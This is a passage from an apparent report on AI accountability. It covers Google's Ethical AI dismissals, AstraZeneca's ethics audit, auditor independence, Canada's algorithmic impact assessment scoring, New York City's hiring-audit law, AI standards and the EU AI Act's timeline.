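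Within 14 months, both Gebru and Mitchell had left Google, where they had led the Ethical AI team together. The dispute began with a research paper, not a SMACTR audit, but it raised the same problem of what happens when managers object to risks reported by the employees whose job is to find them. The paper, which MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained from a co-author outside Google, described the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots.

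Gebru gave her account in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that a senior manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Managers then offered to have a confidential document of criticisms read to her, but would not say who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and received only another order to retract.

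Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave a different account in an email that Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the reviewers found it ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru then threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru denied that she had resigned. According to Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, she had asked for conditions and told Google that she would respond after her holiday. She maintained that Google dismissed her over the email to colleagues.

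Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of its email system the month before. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Google accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell saw the dismissal as punishment. She described "a domino effect of trauma" on the team after Gebru's departure, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

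These accounts leave unclear who behaved badly. But even in Dean's version, he and another manager made the final decision about the paper, and Gebru did not know whom they had consulted. SMACTR would not have changed that. Under it, auditors report their findings to the company's leaders, but it has no rule for what happens if the leaders reject the findings and no protection for an auditor who persists.

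### An audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, studied an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. The company had published its principles in November 2020, and about a year later it hired a professional services firm to assess how far its staff had adopted them. The researchers spent 12 months observing meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. They disclosed that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship and acknowledged that such ties can put pressure on researchers to report good news.

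The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year for one person. The auditors questioned staff and reviewed documents but did not test any models. One employee complained that the questions were only about assumptions and paperwork, and couldn't see what they had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi replied that examining procedures requires less access to secret material than examining code, and can improve future systems as well as current ones. They conceded that examining procedures cannot establish what effects a system will have over time.

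Most of the difficulties were ones any large company might have with a new policy. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that the team did no AI, only standard statistics. AstraZeneca settled such cases with examples instead of a definition. A statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis falls outside the rules, while an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial falls within them. Research staff also tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of it in terms of money and contracts.

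Two of the problems limit what can be concluded from the audit. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for close review, and a division could have put forward its best work. When AstraZeneca had bought a system, neither the company nor the auditors could fully inspect how the supplier had trained it. Mökander and Floridi warned that strict rules for in-house systems might push risky projects out to suppliers.

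Before it started, the audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles and divisions to set up procedures to show that they were following them. But people in some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that explained the principles. The study describes how the audit went but does not measure whether it made any AI system fairer or safer.

### Who hires the auditor

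Mökander and Floridi called AstraZeneca's auditor an independent third party. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) used that term more narrowly. Their classification makes it easier to see what an auditor stands to lose.

- In a first-party audit, a company's own employees check its system, as in SMACTR.
- In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, as AstraZeneca did.
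- In a third-party audit, people with no contract with the company do the work, as in the 2018 study of face analysis.

Contractors can see internal documents but may hope for more business from the same client, while third parties can publish what they like but often lack access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a later paper co-written by Raji, drew on the history of auditing in other fields, where companies have compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, and have used confidentiality agreements to keep findings secret. It criticised lawmakers for relying on audits that the companies themselves commission and control.

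*Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, draws on a list of 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits, along with a survey and ten interviews. Among respondents, 95% thought audits should be compulsory, and 82% thought auditors or companies should disclose at least part of the results. People who work in or near auditing have an obvious reason to favour compulsory audits. Their support for disclosure is more telling, because disclosure would expose their own work to criticism. The paper's recommendations include clear standards for audits, a role for the people a system is most likely to harm, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Without such standards, a buyer learns little from a company's announcement that its product has passed an audit.

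### Claims that outsiders can check

Researchers concerned with the longer-term dangers of AI had reached a similar position by April 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had dozens of contributors from organisations including OpenAI, Google, the Partnership on AI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Like Morley and Mittelstadt, they started from the weakness of principles. They argued that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and engineering practices behind them, not because manufacturers advertise their commitment to safety.

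They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. "Our model is fair" is too vague to qualify, but a developer could claim that the model's error rate for women is within one percentage point of its rate for men on a named test. Verifiable claims could also ease the problem of competition, since a company has less reason to cut corners if it can confirm that its rivals are not doing so.

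Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, four about institutions, three about software and three about hardware. They asked for a task force on how to organise and fund third-party audits, and for red teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. Developers would pay outsiders who found bias or safety faults, and would share information about incidents. Audit trails would record how a safety-critical system was built and used, so that investigators could trace the causes of, for example, a driverless car crash. Governments would give academics more computing power so that they could run large models and check what companies say about them.

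The list treats bias and catastrophic accidents as parts of one problem, which is that outsiders have to trust developers' claims without being able to check them. It cannot fully solve that problem. Brundage and colleagues noted that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

### What studies of industry had found by 2026

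*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what companies have done since then. It reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, covering interviews, surveys and other research with people who work on AI in companies. Five of its nine authors worked at Microsoft Research.

In the earlier studies, fairness checks usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal, and some developers had found bias by chance. From 2023 onwards, more practitioners described regular testing procedures, specialist jobs and internal audits. Some companies had begun to count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Regulation, including rules not yet in force, helped staff persuade managers to pay for the work.

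More than 120 of the papers reported that practitioners lacked the expertise they needed, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. The gaps in knowledge affect how people use the tools. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which does not stop a model from inferring sex from other data. In another, many ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that seemed to justify the model.

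Deng and colleagues also worried about symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and reviews that change none of its decisions. A small study suggests how this can start. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos took 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act to the developers at a start-up where Jarvers was the governance officer. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. Auditors depend on the verification requirements because they produce records that someone outside the team can check.

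Outside evaluation has also grown. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in other organisations to assess risks before releasing models. Deng and colleagues judged that such work is not truly independent when the company pays for it, because the company chooses what gets assessed and controls the terms.

Most of the studies concern older, predictive systems rather than the generative models that now dominate the industry, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers, while only two papers reported controlled experiments. The studies therefore document the growth of routine procedures fairly well, at least as practitioners describe it, but there is very little evidence on whether those procedures make AI systems fairer or safer.

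## Impact assessments, audit laws and standards

Companies could choose whether to write a model card or audit a product, but governments can make such checks compulsory. Canada and New York City made two early attempts. Since 2019, Canada has required its own departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured forecasts of whom an automated system may affect and how, before anyone uses the system. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to commission audits of hiring software.

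### How Canada turns answers into duties

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) proposed a model for public agencies based on environmental impact assessment. An agency would assess its own systems and publish the results before buying any system. The public could then comment, outside researchers could examine the system over time, and people affected by it could challenge the agency. Canada adopted self-assessment and publication but did not require a public comment period.

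The Canadian rules cover systems that make or support decisions about a person's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they may enter the country or receive a benefit. The rules apply to simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. Before using such a system, a department must complete an online questionnaire and publish the results.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

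Suppose a department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit, and its answers give a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points (79%), the score gets no deduction and the system is at Level III. One more mitigation point would pass the 80% mark and reduce the score by 15% to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level II.

The main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* show that this point is important.

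| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

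At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Requirements for staff training and public notice also increase with the level. At the higher levels, a department must explain each refusal to the person affected, while at the lowest it only has to publish a general explanation of common results.

In the scoring, questions about the decision and its effects on people and the environment carry at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. A system could therefore get the worst possible score on all of these questions and still be at Level II, unless it also scored points for its data, its algorithm or the way the project is set up. The Directive describes Level IV as having very high and often irreversible impacts, so a system's score can place it at a different level from the one whose description it fits.

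Consultation counts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87%, and take the full deduction. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower the risk score.

### What departments have published

One set of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model that helps manage the workload of employment insurance claims. On an older version of the questionnaire, the model had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction, and was rated Level I. At that level, the rules did not require peer review or notice to claimants before a decision. Claimants could learn about the model from the assessment if they knew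 to look for it.

Departments were slow to publish assessments. An early article, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that only one had come in, from the Treasury Board itself. In April 2024 the public register had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The database, which the researcher Joanna Redden compiled from access-to-information requests, news reports and parliamentary documents, listed 303 uses of AI by federal agencies and other bodies, The Logic reported. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, found that there were 22 assessments by August 2024, and that nearly half of them concerned the immigration department.

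Many uses of AI involve no decision about a member of the public, and the Directive does not bind every public body, so the difference between 303 and 18 is not a count of broken rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers about 97 institutions and excludes the Canada Revenue Agency. Internal reviewers warned in an unpublished report that the rules were too narrow and could damage public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*.

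Nobody can say with confidence what share of in-scope systems were assessed, because for years the government did not collect that information systematically. In a presentation for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials said one aim was to "increase and verify" compliance. They proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. They also proposed new questions for the assessment, which has since grown from 85 questions to 106.

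In November 2025, the government released a separate register of the AI systems that federal institutions use or are developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Of these systems, 86% were for internal use, which helps to explain why so few had a published impact assessment. The entries described what the software could do and who had made it, but contained little about the judgement and training staff need to use it, or how they handle uncertain results. Das and colleagues called this "visibility without contestability". A person who wants to challenge a decision needs to know where in the process an official could have decided otherwise. The study examined the entries, not the systems in use, so a department may have better safeguards than its entry suggests.

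### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor cannot have helped develop the tool or hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the audited companies choose and pay their auditors.

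The audit centres on the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

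Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied, even though federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. The city left it to candidates, journalists and other authorities to act on the published ratios, and employers remain subject to ordinary discrimination law. A company with a poor result therefore has an obvious reason not to publish it.

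The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it does not measure how well a tool selects candidates. A tool that picked them at random would be useless, yet its ratios would be close to 1. A low ratio can result from differences in who applied, a fault in the tool, or both. The audit need not cover age or disability, even though software that scores video interviews might well disadvantage candidates with a speech impairment.

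The city's rules also narrowed the range of tools the law covers. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information can decide that it needs no audit, and does not have to disclose that decision.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law was working. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to employers with no report, which may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have concluded that their software falls outside the definition. Nobody can tell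 which from their websites, so the study cannot give a rate of violation, but it shows that an applicant would rarely find an audit report or notice.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city department had relied mostly on complaints and received only two. Its officials examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department. A system that depends on complaints was bound to struggle because rejected candidates usually can't tell that software was involved.

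### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even with perfect compliance, an assessment may not capture the harm people experience. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem through the history of impact assessment in other fields. It distinguishes a harm, which happens to a person, from an impact, which is a construct that assessors use to represent the harm so that an organisation can measure it and respond. Somebody has to choose the construct, and one that is convenient for the organisation may represent the harm poorly. In hiring, for example, an impact ratio measures differences in selection rates between groups, but not the experience of a qualified applicant whom software rejects 50 times without explanation.

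In Canada, the department that wants to use a system fills in the impact assessment questionnaire. It can consult the people affected and gets some credit for doing so. Systems rated above Level I need an expert review, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* only recommends including affected groups. New York's auditors have less discretion because the city chose the measure they use, but job candidates have no part in an audit.

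In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman (2022) compared AI ethics tools with established practice in areas such as environmental assessment and financial audit. They found that most of the tools were for people inside the organisation, with little provision for outside verification or for participation by those a system would affect. Environmental assessors typically record conditions before a project begins, consult the public and publish a report that opponents can dispute. Financial auditors check accounts against shared standards, and outsiders verify the result. These older fields are not fully independent, since developers often commission their own environmental assessments and companies pay their own financial auditors, but regulators and courts can reject inadequate work.

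Ayling and Chapman wanted wider participation and more external checks. Metcalf and colleagues wanted people who live with a system to define its impacts together with technical and legal experts, and wanted assessments to go to someone with the authority to demand changes. A companion report, Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), divides an assessment process into ten components so that regulators and advocates can see which are missing. The last component, harms and redress, concerns what happens to people the system has hurt. The Canadian Directive covers part of this by requiring departments to tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision.

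San José, California, ran a pilot in which companies used street images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Before the pilot drew public criticism, the city's digital privacy office had been working with researchers on an assessment process that would let community organisations respond and help set its scope, according to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Participation of this kind lets residents ask whether a city should detect tents at all, which accuracy tests do not address. Better accuracy could even make matters worse for someone living in a tent.

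Community groups have limited time to participate, and an agency can consult them and ignore what they say. So the demand for an authority with power over the project seems to matter more than the demand for consultation alone.

### Standards for a process

A standard is an agreed written specification that an organisation can follow and others can check. Standards could in principle give internal auditors the requirements they lacked in 2020. But the main standards from this period mostly specify how an organisation should work and let the organisation decide what result is good enough.

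IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an association of engineers, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system. A team describes how people will use the system, consults stakeholders about the values at stake, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. For a care robot, privacy might become a requirement that the camera switch off in the bathroom. The standard does not define how much privacy is enough, or which value should take priority when privacy conflicts with safety.

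The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted its AI Risk Management Framework in 2021 and 2022 and issued it in January 2023. It is voluntary and groups the work under four functions:

- Govern: set policies and assign responsibility.
- Map: establish what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat, and how.

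NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation, or to any law that applies.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, specifies a management system for AI. An organisation must set a policy and objectives, assess risks and impacts, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows certification by an outside body. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether its products are fair. A company could in principle hold one while selling a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.60, provided it had identified the risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with it.

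Writing standards this way makes sense because one document can serve both a bank and a hospital, and an international committee would have trouble agreeing on a maximum gap in error rates for both. But companies are then left to make the hardest choice themselves, as Mittelstadt found they were in 2019.

Certification schemes also tend to apply late in a project. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, examined a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2025 it listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI, including 24 trust or quality marks. The marks mostly applied to testing and operation, and much less often to planning or data collection, when changes are easiest to make.

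### From guidelines to law in the European Union

The European Union went further than any of these bodies by turning part of a list of principles into binding law. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and fairness. The group attached a draft list of questions, which more than 350 organisations helped test. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020. One question is whether the organisation has procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Organisations assessed themselves, and no one checked their answers or penalised bad ones.

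The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Several of the seven requirements became legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Providers have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act left social and environmental well-being, another of the seven, mainly to voluntary codes. It entered into force in August 2024. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

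Like the guidelines before it, the Act relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems outside biometrics and regulated products. The provider checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside body. The Act also leaves much of the detail to European technical standards. A provider that follows the officially recognised ones is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties, so the people who write the standards will largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy means.

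The Act requires public bodies, and private firms that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups could suffer and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. They must also notify a regulator of the results, but they don't have to consult the groups concerned.

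None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies had fallen behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting amendment of July 2026 moved their start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.
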